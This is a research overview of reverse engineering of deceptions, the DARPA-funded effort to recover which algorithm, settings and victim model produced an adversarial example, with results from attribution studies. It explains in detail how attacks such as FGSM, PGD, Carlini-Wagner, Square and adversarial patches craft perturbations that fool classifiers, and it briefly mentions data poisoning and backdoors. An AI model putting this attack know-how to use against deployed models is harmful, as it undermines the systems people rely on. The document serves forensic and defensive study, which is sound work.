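# Reverse engineering of deceptions: recovering how adversarial attacks were made

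## Adversarial attacks and the traces they leave

Reverse engineering of deceptions (RED) is the attempt to work out, from a manipulated input alone, which algorithm and settings the attacker used, which model they computed the manipulation against, and what they were trying to achieve. The input may be an image, a recording, a text or a set of training data. DARPA, the US defence research agency, named the task in 2020. Much of the work concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get them wrong.

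The usual setting is an image classifier, a neural network that takes in pixel values and returns a score for each label on a list. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the attack as a search: given an image and a wrong label, find the smallest change that makes the network return that label. Later authors mostly write the change as δ:

x' = x + δ

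Here x is the benign input, x' the adversarial example and δ the perturbation. An attack is targeted if the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. In *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) write the perturbation as δ = A(x, θ, ε), where A is the attack algorithm, θ is the parameters of the victim model (the model against which the attacker computes δ), and ε is the permitted strength.

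RED may be possible because, in that formula, δ depends on the algorithm, the victim model and the strength, so some information about each may be recoverable from it. But an investigator normally has only x', which combines δ with a benign image that is much larger in magnitude. *AdvEst* (2022), a paper on speech systems, points out that the benign part does not help identify the attack.

### Limits on the size of δ

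An attacker who wants to go unnoticed has to keep δ small, and "small" can mean several things. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula for the family of measures in use:

- L0 counts how many pixels changed, however large each change.
- L1 adds up the sizes of all the changes, ignoring plus and minus signs.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line length: square the changes, add them, take the root.
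- L-infinity (L∞) is the largest single change. A limit on it gives every pixel the same ceiling and lets the attacker alter all of them.

None of these matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner concede. L∞ limits are usually given in pixel levels from 0 to 255, so "ε = 8" and "ε = 8/255" mean the same thing.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) use a linear model to explain why changes of a few levels can overturn a classification. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If every input shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights and n is the number of inputs. No input changes by more than ε, but the change in the output grows with n, and a colour image 224 pixels square contains about 150,000 numbers.

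### One gradient, two traces

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper, carries this over to neural networks. The attacker runs the image through the victim model and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. Backpropagation, the routine that also trains networks, then yields the gradient: for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel's value goes up. FGSM keeps only the signs and takes one step:

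δ = ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

Goodfellow and colleagues changed how GoogLeNet, an image network, classified a photograph by altering each pixel value by no more than the smallest bit of an 8-bit image.

If an image has three numbers and the gradient is (3, −1, 0.5), FGSM with a limit of 2 gives the perturbation (2, −2, 2). Another attacker might divide the gradient by its L2 length instead of taking signs, a variant that *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) lists as "Fast Gradient L2". The length is √(9 + 1 + 0.25), or about 3.20, so a step of length 2 is about (1.87, −0.62, 0.31).

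| Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Approximate rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM: (2, −2, 2) | 3 | 6 | 3.46 | 2 | 9 |
| L2 step: (1.87, −0.62, 0.31) | 3 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.87 | 6.4 |

Both rows use the same image, victim and gradient, yet the perturbations look nothing alike. Each is the best single step under its own limit, so an attacker who disguised one as the other would weaken the attack. For example, the FGSM step shrunk to an L2 length of 2 raises the loss by only 5.2. Every entry of the FGSM step has the same size, so anyone who had the step could read off ε, but would learn only the signs of the victim's gradient. The L2 step also reveals the relative sizes of the gradient's entries, because it is proportional to the gradient.

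Saving the image makes this less distinct because it rounds pixel levels to whole numbers. The L2 step becomes (2, −1, 0), while the FGSM step stays the same.

### The other attack algorithms

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step. In the version from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the attacker starts from a random point inside the limit, takes a small sign step, moves any value outside the limit back to the edge, recomputes the gradient and repeats. For training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the paper used seven steps of size 2 and a limit of 8. A pixel whose gradient keeps its sign will usually end up changed by +8 or −8, while one whose gradient changes sign along the way can end up anywhere in between. PGD also works with an L2 limit.

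When they restarted PGD many times on the same image, the runs reached nearly the same loss, but the perturbations lay at angles close to 90 degrees to one another and were about as far apart as random points inside the limit. So a signature of PGD, meaning a trace from which one could infer the algorithm or its settings, has to be a statistical regularity that the runs share, since it can hardly be a fixed pattern of pixels.

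*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest L2 change that moves an image into another class. For a linear two-class model, the exact solution is to move straight towards the boundary by a distance equal to the model's score divided by the length of its gradient. With the gradient (3, −1, 0.5) and a score of 6.4, that distance is 2. The move is the L2 step from the table with its signs reversed, because the attacker is now pushing a score down. Real networks have curved boundaries, so DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, moves to the nearest boundary, and repeats until the label flips. It then lengthens the total change by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary. Its perturbations were about five times smaller than FGSM's when measured in L2, a measure FGSM was not designed for.

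The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) puts size and success into one quantity and minimises it:

size of δ + c · f(x + δ)

The term f compares the score of the attacker's chosen label with the highest score among the other labels, and it reaches zero once the chosen label scores highest. The constant c sets the weight given to success relative to the size of the perturbation δ. Carlini and Wagner search for a c just large enough for the attack to succeed, using 20 rounds of bisection with 10,000 optimisation steps each. The search is slow, but the perturbations it finds can be so small that rounding to whole pixel levels sometimes undoes them, and the attack then needs a repair step. The L2 version is the most common. The L0 version runs the L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixels that contribute least, and there is also an L∞ version. The attack has no fixed ε, so the size of δ varies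 from image to image, and this variation is a clue to which attack was used.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search instead of the gradient. Under an L∞ limit, the attacker first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each set at random to +ε or −ε in every colour channel. The attacker then repeatedly picks a square at a random position, sets each colour channel inside it to +ε or −ε, queries the model, and keeps the change only if the model's scores move in the desired direction. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, and the search stops at the first success, so an attack that succeeds early should leave most of the stripes visible. Nearly every value of δ is +ε or −ε, as with FGSM, so counting the values would barely distinguish the two attacks, but the arrangement of stripes and blocks does.

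Patch attacks don't have to be imperceptible. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) replace part of the picture with a patch that works in any scene. They optimise the patch by gradient descent over many images, at random positions, sizes and rotations, to maximise the average probability of the target label. A classifier labelled a photographed banana "banana" with 97% confidence, then "toaster" with 99% confidence after they placed a printed sticker beside the banana. Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, also have a "patch" class, but their patches stay within an L∞ limit and so leave a much fainter trace.

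FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and CW all need the victim model's gradient, and so does Brown and colleagues' patch. The US standards institute NIST (2025), which maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, calls these white-box attacks, meaning that the attacker has full knowledge of the model. Square is a score-based black-box attack, which uses only the scores that the model returns. Decision-based black-box attacks use only the final label. Adversarial examples often transfer between models, so an attacker without access to the target model can compute δ on a substitute and use the result against the target. Brown and colleagues did this when they trained a patch on four networks and tried it on a fifth. In such cases the victim model, meaning the one that shaped δ, is the substitute.

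### Resisting, detecting and explaining an attack

Most research on adversarial examples aims to make models robust, so that perturbations within some limit no longer change the answer. The best-known method is adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, trained this way, correctly classified 87.3% of benign images and 45.8% of images under a 20-step PGD attack. Eight years later, NIST still described robustness without loss of accuracy as an open problem.

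Detection means deciding whether someone has attacked an input. NIST cites work showing that this is as hard as building a defence, and the attacks in a single study got past ten published detectors.

RED is concerned with how an attack was made, and Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, stress that this differs from detection. A perfect detector could be useless for RED. They point out that PGD and Square, run with the same limit against the same network, might have produced indistinguishable perturbations, in which case no method could have told them apart. Experiments since 2021 have found, however, that classifiers can separate many attacks, most easily when they have the true perturbation. Attribution means identifying the tool that made an attacked input, while attacker attribution, which means identifying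 the person or group behind it, requires a different kind of evidence.

All of this assumes that the attacker uses optimisation. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers picked out 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation-based attacks, so a catalogue of FGSM and PGD signatures would have been of little use for analysing them.

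### Reading the test results

Attribution studies mostly report accuracy, the share of inputs assigned to the right class, which means little without the number of classes. Given only attacked images, Nicholson and Emanuele's classifier reached 54.8% with 17 classes, where guessing would score about 6%. Souri and colleagues' classifier reached 57.5% with six classes, where guessing would score about 17% if the classes are equally common. The number of classes depends on what the classifier has to identify. *AdvEst* lists three options: the type of size limit, the algorithm, or the two combined. Nicholson and Emanuele also treat each value of ε as a separate class, so their classifier can identify the right algorithm and still be marked wrong because it chose the wrong ε.

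Both figures come from closed-set tests, in which every attack in the test also appeared in training. A closed-set classifier always returns one of its known labels, so it will label a new attack as an older one, possibly with high confidence. An open-set test includes tools that were absent from training. Even then, the task is usually modest. *Proto-LeakNet* (2025), which was tested on synthetic faces, by its own description only sorts images into "known" and "unknown" sources and does not try to identify the unknown ones.

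*Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) split 27 image generators into 17 known and 10 unseen, and repeated the split five times. Closed-set accuracy was 95.8%. The open-set score, which has a maximum of 1 and rewards both identifying known generators and rejecting unknown ones, averaged 0.875. The two figures are not directly comparable. The classifier was worst at rejecting fine-tuned variants of a known generator, which it confidently assigned to a related generator.

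A method needs a threshold to reject unknowns. *IncreFA* (2026), another method for image generators, labels an image's source as unseen when the classifier's highest probability falls below a set value. A higher value catches more unseen sources but also causes more false alarms on known ones. Detectors of attacks face the same trade-off. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally frequent. For example, if one setting gives 2% false alarms and 20% misses, and another that flags more inputs gives 8% of each, the EER is 8%. A score that carries no information flags the same share q of both groups, so its false alarm rate is q and its miss rate is 1 − q. These are equal only when q is one half, so the EER at chance is 50% however many tools are involved.

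The EER does not account for how rare attacks are. If one input in a thousand is an attack, a detector working at an EER of 5% will raise about fifty false alarms for every attack it catches.

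## The DARPA programme of 2020 and its aims

DARPA announced RED, a two-phase programme, on 1 July 2020. Phase 1 would produce algorithms that automatically identify the toolchain behind an attack, which consists of the attacker's algorithm and its settings, the software, the source model and any later processing. Phase 2 would develop databases that could hold a very large number of toolchains, to support attribution and defence. Route Fifty's news report *Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks* quotes the call at length and gives much of the agency's reasoning.

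The official notice, preserved in SAM Daily's *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED)* (2020), goes well beyond adversarial examples. It covers attacks on machine-learning models both in training and in use, as well as falsified images, video, audio and text that deceive people. In a training-time attack, someone tampers with a model's training data so that the model makes the errors the attacker wants. The evidence may be a handful of examples in a very large training set, and an investigator who looks only at the model's later inputs could miss it. Falsified media need not fool any model, and the changes can be large as long as the viewer accepts the result.

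DARPA already had a programme on falsified media, Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), which it had presented to industry in August 2019 as an effort to detect, attribute and characterise such media (DARPA, 2019). Researchers elsewhere were starting to trace images to the generators that made them. RED added the study of attacks on models and the plan for a database.

### The altered video

DARPA gave the example of an intelligence analyst reviewing a video. Before the analyst sees it, an attacker changes the identity of a person in the footage so that the analyst blames the wrong party. A RED system would isolate the inserted or altered data and check whether it shares characteristics with the output of other deepfake algorithms. The comparison might suggest that the attacker used a public tool, a modified version of one, or something completely new.

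In the notation for adversarial examples, isolating the altered data means estimating δ from x', and making the comparison means classifying δ. Later researchers often worked on these steps separately. DARPA expected real cases to be far more complex than its example, because an attacker may combine several tools, including some that hide the deception.

### What the tools were supposed to reveal

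DARPA hoped, first, to find clues about who had made an attack. If the same unusual toolchain turns up in two incidents, the same group may be responsible for both. The official notice says only that recovering the tools "may aid in identifying an adversary".

The analysis might also reveal the attacker's goals. In the video example, the inserted face suggests whom the attacker wanted to incriminate. A perturbation can be harder to interpret. *SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) proved that for linear models, an observed attack does not uniquely identify the attacker who made it.

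The tools used in an attack could also indicate the attacker's skill. Even a slight modification to a public tool requires some knowledge, while an attack unrelated to any known tool may come from someone highly skilled and well resourced. Such evidence gives at best a lower limit on skill, since a skilled attacker can also use a public tool unchanged.

Help in choosing a defence is the benefit that depends least on knowing the attacker. Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021) point out in *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* that a defender who knows an attack's parameters can run adversarial training against that attack more accurately. DARPA also wanted to find each adversary's weaknesses and develop targeted responses at scale.

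The programme could also deter attackers if they feared exposure. The official notice doesn't mention deterrence, which would require identifying the attackers.

### The long-term criteria

DARPA acknowledged that researchers could already detect or defend against some attacks, but said that their techniques failed in real situations, where the defender has neither direct access to the network nor a large training set. Its criteria for RED in the long term follow from that complaint:

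- **Little or no prior knowledge of the tools.** A classifier that can answer only "FGSM" or "PGD" does not meet this criterion, however accurate it is.
- **Few examples per attack.** The system should learn a toolchain's signature from a minimal number of attacks, since an investigator may have only two or three.
- **Automatic grouping.** The system should sort attacks into families of related toolchains without anyone naming the families beforehand.
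- **Use across different kinds of deception.** The same techniques should work for attacks on models and for manipulated media.
- **Internet scale.** The system should cope with the volume of material online, where even a low false alarm rate would swamp investigators.

Later results should be judged against these five criteria, because they describe the conditions under which an investigator would have to work. Accuracy in a closed-set test with thousands of examples of each attack is weak evidence that a method meets any of them. Still, it would be unfair to fault the first projects for missing all five, because DARPA wanted those projects to produce approaches that would generalise broadly, and roadmaps for highly automated systems that would meet many of the long-term goals.

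### Money and time

RED was a deliberately small programme within AI Exploration, a DARPA scheme for short, high-risk projects that test whether a topic deserves more investment. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, companies had until 30 July 2020 to submit eight-page proposals, and Matt Turek was the programme manager.

DARPA's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2019) gives the scheme's general rules. Phase 1 is a feasibility study lasting about three to nine months, and Phase 2 is a proof of concept lasting about nine to fifteen. DARPA did not expect the two together to exceed 18 months. Each award could not exceed $1 million for both phases, including any money the recipient contributed. Total funding for a topic depended on the quality of the proposals and the funds available, and DARPA's web page on RED gives no total.

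DARPA intended to make awards within 90 days of a call. On that timetable, the RED projects would have started by about October 2020 and finished by about spring 2022. The agency planned no follow-on purchases, although it could extend an agreement if a useful prototype was achievable.

Under these rules, Phase 2 was optional. The government could fund Phase 1 alone and decide about the rest later, depending on the first results and the remaining money. For RED, this meant that DARPA could drop the database.

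### The teams

The best-documented award went to the University of Maryland and Johns Hopkins University. Herd, in *Soheil Feizi Funded by DARPA to Develop Adversarial Counterattack Program*, gives its value as $971,000, just under the ceiling, and its length as two years, longer than the scheme anticipated. Soheil Feizi of Maryland led the project with René Vidal, Najim Dehak and Jesús Villalba of Johns Hopkins. They planned to extract signatures from attacks, then use these signatures to group similar toolchains and recognise new ones.

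The Johns Hopkins researchers studied attacks on systems that recognise speakers or transcribe speech. In *Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks against Speaker and Speech Recognition Systems*, Villalba, Joshi and colleagues (2021) took the term "attack signatures" from DARPA. They tried to name known attacks, to decide whether two recordings contained the same attack, and to recognise attacks absent from the training data so that they could later add them to a database. The last two tasks bear directly on the long-term criteria. An investigator with a few samples from an unknown toolchain could compare recordings in this way to find more attacks by the same person. *AdvEst* continued this work under the same contract.

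Another group, at Michigan State and Northeastern universities, worked on images. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2022) acknowledges support from RED. It aimed to recover the perturbation and the regions of the picture that reveal what the attacker wanted the model to see. The problem was nearly new. Yuguang Yao, a member of the group, later wrote a dissertation on the subject, *Reverse Engineer of Deceptions* (2025). The closest earlier work that Yao identifies is a 2020 method by Pang and colleagues, which used model queries to infer the attacker's target class and covered only black-box attacks.

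The link to RED is less certain for two other groups. Researchers at the University of Oregon and the University of California's Irvine and San Diego campuses studied attacks on text classifiers. Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) thank DARPA in *TCAB* without naming the programme. Their agreement number, HR00112090135, is only three higher than the Johns Hopkins number, HR00112090132, and their aims match the call, so RED probably funded the work.

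Goebel and colleagues, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and the company Mayachitra, trained a single network to detect whether an image had been attacked and to identify the attack algorithm, its settings and the victim model. They cite the RED call and use its name in their paper's title. However, their DARPA agreement appears from its number, HR00111990080, to date from the 2019 fiscal year, before the call.

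### What became of the database

There appears to be no public database of the kind of toolchains DARPA wanted, and no official account of what RED achieved. DARPA's *RED* page still lists developing databases as an aim and gives no results or end date. In May 2022, when the 18 months should have been over, the Pentagon's office for operational testing published a short project description, DOT&E's *RED* (2022). It names Bruce Draper as project lead and repeats the aims. Three years later, Yao's dissertation still described the databases as something RED sought to support.

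In its rules for AI Exploration, DARPA anticipated that some recipients would need its permission before publishing, so unpublished results may exist. Outsiders can assess only the teams' own papers and data.

TCAB, a collection of attacks on text classifiers, comes closest to the database described in DARPA's call. It contains 1,504,607 successful attacks on three language models, which Asthana and colleagues trained on six English data sets to judge sentiment or detect abuse. They generated the attacks with two public toolkits, TextAttack and OpenAttack, and published code for adding new attacks, victim models and data. The TextBugger algorithm appears twice among the twelve attack classes, once from each toolkit, so its labels distinguish the software as well as the algorithm. This comes closer to DARPA's idea of a toolchain than most later studies do.

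TCAB is a set of examples for training and testing classifiers, whereas DARPA wanted a searchable catalogue of signatures so that an analyst could check a new attack against old ones. The researchers made every attack in TCAB themselves, so they knew the correct labels. A working database would have to take in attacks of unknown origin and group the related ones.

The quantity of data also differs. TCAB averages about 125,000 attacks per class, and *AdvEst* used about 190,000 attacked recordings for training. Researchers can produce this much data by running public code for long enough, which a defender facing a new tool cannot do.

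Asthana and colleagues assume that many attackers will use the most convenient tools, such as public implementations, instead of writing their own. Much of the value of a toolchain database depends on this assumption. If it holds, a database of moderate size would cover many attacks. But if the attackers who matter most build their own tools, the database could at best link their later attacks to their earlier ones.

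### Attacks on machines and deceptions of humans

By 2024 there was enough research for a monograph of about 100 pages, *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions on Machine- and Human-Centric Attacks* (Yao, Guo and colleagues, 2024). The monograph divides the field by whether the attacker wants to fool a model or a person.

Machine-centric attacks are adversarial examples. The monograph has one chapter on recovering the perturbation and another on inferring attributes of the victim model, a task called model parsing. Other researchers had inferred a model's attributes by querying it and studying its outputs, but in RED the investigator has only the attacked images.

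Human-centric attacks use generated or manipulated images to mislead people. For these attacks, model parsing means inferring a generator's settings from its images, and one method in the monograph infers 37 settings together. Another chapter covers manipulation localisation, which marks the altered part of an image. Localisation does not show how the attacker made the change, but it corresponds to the first step in DARPA's video example, isolating the altered data.

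The monograph covers less ground than the call did. It deals with images, not speech or text, and has no chapter on training-time attacks. Yao's dissertation partly fills the gap on training-time attacks. It includes backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in a model during training, among the deceptions to reverse-engineer, and it includes a study of poisoned data in image generators. The monograph's introduction lists the adversary's identity among the things RED tries to infer, but no chapter is about identity.

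Some attacks belong to both categories. An attacker could generate a fake portrait to deceive people, then add a small perturbation to get it past an automatic detector. An investigator would then have to separate the generator's fingerprint from the perturbation's signature in the same pixels. DARPA's warning about toolchains with several tools applies to this case, but the monograph treats the two problems in separate chapters with different methods.

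## Naming the attack algorithm from a single image, 2021 to 2023

In most early RED experiments on images, researchers tried to name the attack algorithm, which they treated as an ordinary classification problem. They attacked a standard set of pictures with several algorithms, labelled each result with the algorithm used, and trained a neural network to predict the label. The experiments differed mainly in the network's input, which was the attacked image, a filtered version of it, the true perturbation, or an estimate of the perturbation.

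### Three algorithms on small images

In *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (2021), Dotter, Xie and colleagues at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, gave their classifier only the attacked image. They took the idea of attribution from cybersecurity, where analysts use an intruder's malware and habits to link an attack to a known group.

They trained three image networks (AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50) on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. They attacked these networks with FGSM, DeepFool and CW, kept only the attacks that succeeded, and trained an eight-layer network to tell the three algorithms apart. They assumed the image was already known to be an attack, so there was no class for benign images. The three classes were the same size, so guessing would score 33%.

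| Attacks compared | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| CW, DeepFool and FGSM, all with L2 | 70–78% | 66–78% |
| CW with L2, DeepFool and FGSM with L∞ | 50–58% | 99–100% |

On CIFAR-10, the classifier recognised 97% to 99% of the FGSM images in the L2 comparison across the three victim models, so nearly all its errors were on CW and DeepFool images. In the L∞ comparison, it recognised only 10% of the DeepFool attacks on VGG16 and 16% of the CW attacks on ResNet50, both well below chance. CW and DeepFool each search for the smallest change that fools the model, which may be why their results look alike.

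Dotter and colleagues did not explain the near-perfect L∞ results on MNIST. The results are probably this good because the digits have a plain black background, where even a faint uniform change is easy to detect.

They also tried to identify the settings of each algorithm, with three values to choose from. On CIFAR-10, the classifier identified DeepFool's overshoot, the extra length it adds to the final change, 28% to 36% of the time, which is chance level. It identified the ε of FGSM under an L∞ limit 67% to 70% of the time, but on MNIST it identified ε only 32% of the time with every victim model.

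That last failure probably came from how the classifier was trained. The three values of ε were about 8, 26 and 51 pixel levels, which differ greatly on a black background. A classifier that gave every image the same label would score 33%. In *Scalable Attribution of Adversarial Attacks via Multi-Task Learning* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2023), a classifier had to choose among twenty values of ε and five victim models. It correctly identified the algorithm, the victim and ε together for 98.9% of the FGSM attacks on MNIST.

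The MITRE classifier may have sorted images by the amount of noise in them, since the three algorithms produce perturbations of different sizes. Dotter and colleagues tried to check this by comparing only perturbations of similar size, but the resulting groups were too unequal to support a conclusion. They also counted any result significantly above chance as successful attribution. That standard is enough to show that some trace exists, but it is far too low for an investigator.

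### Two filters from image forensics

In the same year, Goebel and colleagues tried to make the trace more visible before classifying it. They applied two filters that forensic analysts already used to find edited or computer-generated images.

The Laplacian filter replaces each pixel value with the sum of its eight neighbours' values minus eight times its own. In a flat area where every pixel has level 100, the result is 0. If an attack raises one of those pixels to 101 and lowers its neighbours to 99, the filter returns 8 × 99 − 8 × 101 = −16 at that pixel. It has removed the picture's brightness and amplified the small change. But the filter also keeps the picture's edges. Where an area of level 100 meets an area of level 200, a pixel on the darker side of the border has three neighbours at 200, and the result is 300.

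A co-occurrence matrix counts pairs of neighbouring pixel values. For horizontal pairs in one colour channel, the entry in row i and column j is the number of times a pixel of level i has a pixel of level j immediately to its right. In a flat area of level 100, every pair falls in the cell (100, 100). After an FGSM attack with a step of 1, the pixels have level 99 or 101, and the pairs spread over four cells around that one. Goebel and colleagues computed six matrices for each image, for horizontal and vertical pairs in three colour channels, and passed them to the classifier as a six-channel image. The matrices discard the position of every pixel, so they remove most of what the picture shows but keep its fine texture.

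The test used photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 categories. The attacks were FGSM with a step of 1 or 3 pixel levels, and PGD with a step of 1 or 3 and either 8 or 16 repetitions. Each of these six variants was computed against two victim models, VGG16 and ResNet50. The 12 combinations plus unattacked images made 13 classes, so random guessing would score just under 8%.

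| Task | No filter | Laplacian | Co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked or unattacked | 92.1% | 95.5% | 97.0% |
| Unattacked, FGSM or PGD | 91.9% | 96.1% | 97.8% |
| All 13 classes | 92.8% | 76.6% | 83.5% |

Both filters made it easier to name the algorithm, but the unfiltered images gave the best result on all 13 classes. The filtered versions lost accuracy mainly because the classifier mixed up the victim models. With co-occurrence matrices, for example, it attributed 75% of the weakest FGSM attacks on VGG16 to ResNet50. The information about the victim is probably in the location of the changes, which the matrices discard.

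The weakest attacks were also the hardest to identify without a filter. The classifier correctly identified at least 95% of the images in every PGD class, but only 76% and 70% in the two classes of FGSM with a step of 1. It labelled 24% of the images with the weakest attacks on VGG16 as unattacked.

Goebel and colleagues also wanted to estimate settings that were not among the 13 classes. Once the classifier has chosen an algorithm, they take all the classes that belong to it and average their settings, using the classifier's outputs as weights:

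estimate = Σ (pᵢ · yᵢ) / Σ yᵢ

Here pᵢ is the setting of class i and yᵢ is the output for that class. If the network gives 0.6 to FGSM with a step of 1 and 0.2 to FGSM with a step of 3, the estimated step is (0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 3) / 0.8 = 1.5.

The outputs are never negative, so the average cannot fall outside the range of the trained values. An FGSM attack with a step of 8 would be estimated at 3 at most, however clear its trace. Goebel and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest training on a wider range of settings, though estimates would still be confined to that wider range.

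They tested the method within the training range, on images that included a step size of 2 and 12 repetitions, neither of which had appeared in training. The root-mean-square error for the step size was between 0.47 and 0.68, depending on the filter and the algorithm. This was better than always answering 2, which would give an error of 0.82 if the three step sizes were equally common. For the number of repetitions, the error was between 3.4 and 4.2, so no version of the method beat always answering 12, which would give about 3.3. The average lands near 12 only if the network divides its output between 8 and 16, but training had pushed the network to separate those two as sharply as possible.

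### Classifying the perturbation

Souri and colleagues measured how much the image content interferes with identifying the attack. They trained the same kind of network twice, first on attacked images alone and then on attacked images together with the true perturbation. The six classes were clean images, PGD, DeepFool, CW with L2, CW with L∞, and a faint patch. They computed the attacks against four victim models, limiting the perturbation to 4, 8 or 16 pixel levels for algorithms that have such a limit. On CIFAR-10, adding the true perturbation raised accuracy from 57.5% to 94.2%.

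Part of that rise comes from clean images, whose true perturbation is zero everywhere and so is easy for a classifier to recognize. Accuracy on them went from 12% to 100%. But average accuracy across the five attack classes also rose, from 59% with images alone to 94% with the true perturbation.

An investigator doesn't have the true perturbation δ, so Souri and colleagues built REDRL (Reverse Engineering of Deceptions via Residual Learning) to estimate it. A reconstruction network estimates the benign image from the attacked one. Subtracting this reconstruction from the attacked image leaves a residual, which serves as the estimate of δ. A second network, the attack classifier, identifies the attack from the residual and the attacked image. The reconstruction network has no skip connections, which carry the input directly to later layers, because these would let the perturbation pass into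 the reconstruction.

Four losses train the system together:

- **Pixel loss.** This is the L1 distance between the reconstruction and the benign image.
- **Feature loss.** A separate network, VGG16, processes both pictures, and the loss is the L2 distance between its intermediate outputs. It penalises differences in content that a pixel-by-pixel comparison may underrate.
- **Label loss.** An image classifier trained on clean pictures should give the reconstruction the same label as the benign image.
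- **Attack loss.** The attack classifier should name the right attack.

The attack and label losses each have a weight of 1, the feature loss 0.1 and the pixel loss 0.01. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent for each type of input. Every input included the attacked image.

| Class | Image only: CIFAR-10 | Image only: Tiny ImageNet | With true δ: CIFAR-10 | With true δ: Tiny ImageNet | With estimate: CIFAR-10 | With estimate: Tiny ImageNet |
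|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12.0 | 62.5 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | 99.7 |
| PGD | 73.5 | 88.7 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| DeepFool | 56.2 | 53.2 | 99.9 | 64.0 | 97.4 | 75.3 |
| CW, L2 | 73.4 | 28.0 | 98.6 | 96.4 | 96.6 | 66.3 |
| CW, L∞ | 33.4 | 24.2 | 71.6 | 92.7 | 74.1 | 57.7 |
| Patch | 58.4 | 73.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| All | 57.5 | 59.4 | 94.2 | 95.7 | 94.2 | 85.5 |

Tiny ImageNet contains 64×64-pixel images in 200 classes and is more varied than CIFAR-10. Souri and colleagues think this variety made the benign images harder to reconstruct.

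In a few cells, the estimated perturbation gives higher accuracy than the true perturbation δ, most clearly for DeepFool on Tiny ImageNet (75.3% against 64.0%) and for CW with L∞ on CIFAR-10 (74.1% against 71.6%). This can happen because the attack loss trains the reconstruction network as well as the attack classifier, so it favours residuals that are easy to classify, whether or not they match δ. On Tiny ImageNet, for example, REDRL recognised 99.9% of PGD attacks, although the network had not restored the images well. After reconstruction, ResNet50 correctly labelled only 37.8% of the PGD images, compared with 65.1% of clean ones. Recovering the original image became a separate line of RED research.

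REDRL may also have done better on DeepFool because it divided images differently among similar attacks. Compared with the classifier given the true perturbation, it scored 11 points higher on DeepFool but 30 points lower on CW with L2 and 35 points lower on CW with L∞. Averaged over the three classes, REDRL scored 66% and the classifier scored 84%.

Souri and colleagues removed some of the losses to see what each contributed. With only the pixel and attack losses, accuracy was 90.6% on CIFAR-10 and 81.9% on Tiny ImageNet, so the feature and label losses together added about four points. Every version used the attack loss to train the reconstruction network, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of estimating δ from the benefit of training a larger network to name attacks.

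They also found differences inside the victim models. For each filter, they measured how strongly the loss depended on the filter's parameters, relative to that filter's usual level. PGD, CW with L2 and the patch attack mostly affected the final layers, DeepFool the earlier ones, and CW with L∞ almost all of them. These profiles are averages over a whole test set and require access to the victim model, so they would be of limited use to someone with a single image.

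### Subtracting a compressed copy

REDRL needs pairs of attacked and benign images for training, and its estimates may work only for attacks like those in its training data. Nicholson and Emanuele looked for a way to estimate δ without any knowledge of the attack. They worked at a small company, Embedded Intelligence, under DARPA agreement HR00112090134. That number falls between those of the Johns Hopkins and TCAB projects, so RED probably funded this work too.

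Their method estimates the perturbation using JPEG, the ordinary image format. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the fine ones most heavily. Earlier research on defences had found that this can remove an adversarial perturbation. To recover the perturbation instead, Nicholson and Emanuele compressed the attacked image and subtracted the compressed copy from it, leaving what JPEG had removed. The difference contains much of the perturbation, along with some of the photograph's own fine detail.

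They attacked a ResNet50 with FGSM, PGD under an L∞ limit, PGD under an L2 limit, Square, and a universal patch. The first four had four values of ε each, which gives 17 classes with the patch. The L∞ limits were 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixel levels. The photographs came from ten ImageNet classes, and the training set contained 124,156 attacked images. For each type of input they trained four copies of a new ResNet50 from random starting weights:

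| Input | Accuracy | Standard deviation over four runs |
|---|---|---|
| True perturbation | 99.4% | 0.15 |
| Image minus JPEG copy, quality 75 | 85.05% | 0.83 |
| Image minus JPEG copy, quality 25 | 84.49% | 1.46 |
| Image minus compressed-sensing copy | 55.39% | 1.87 |
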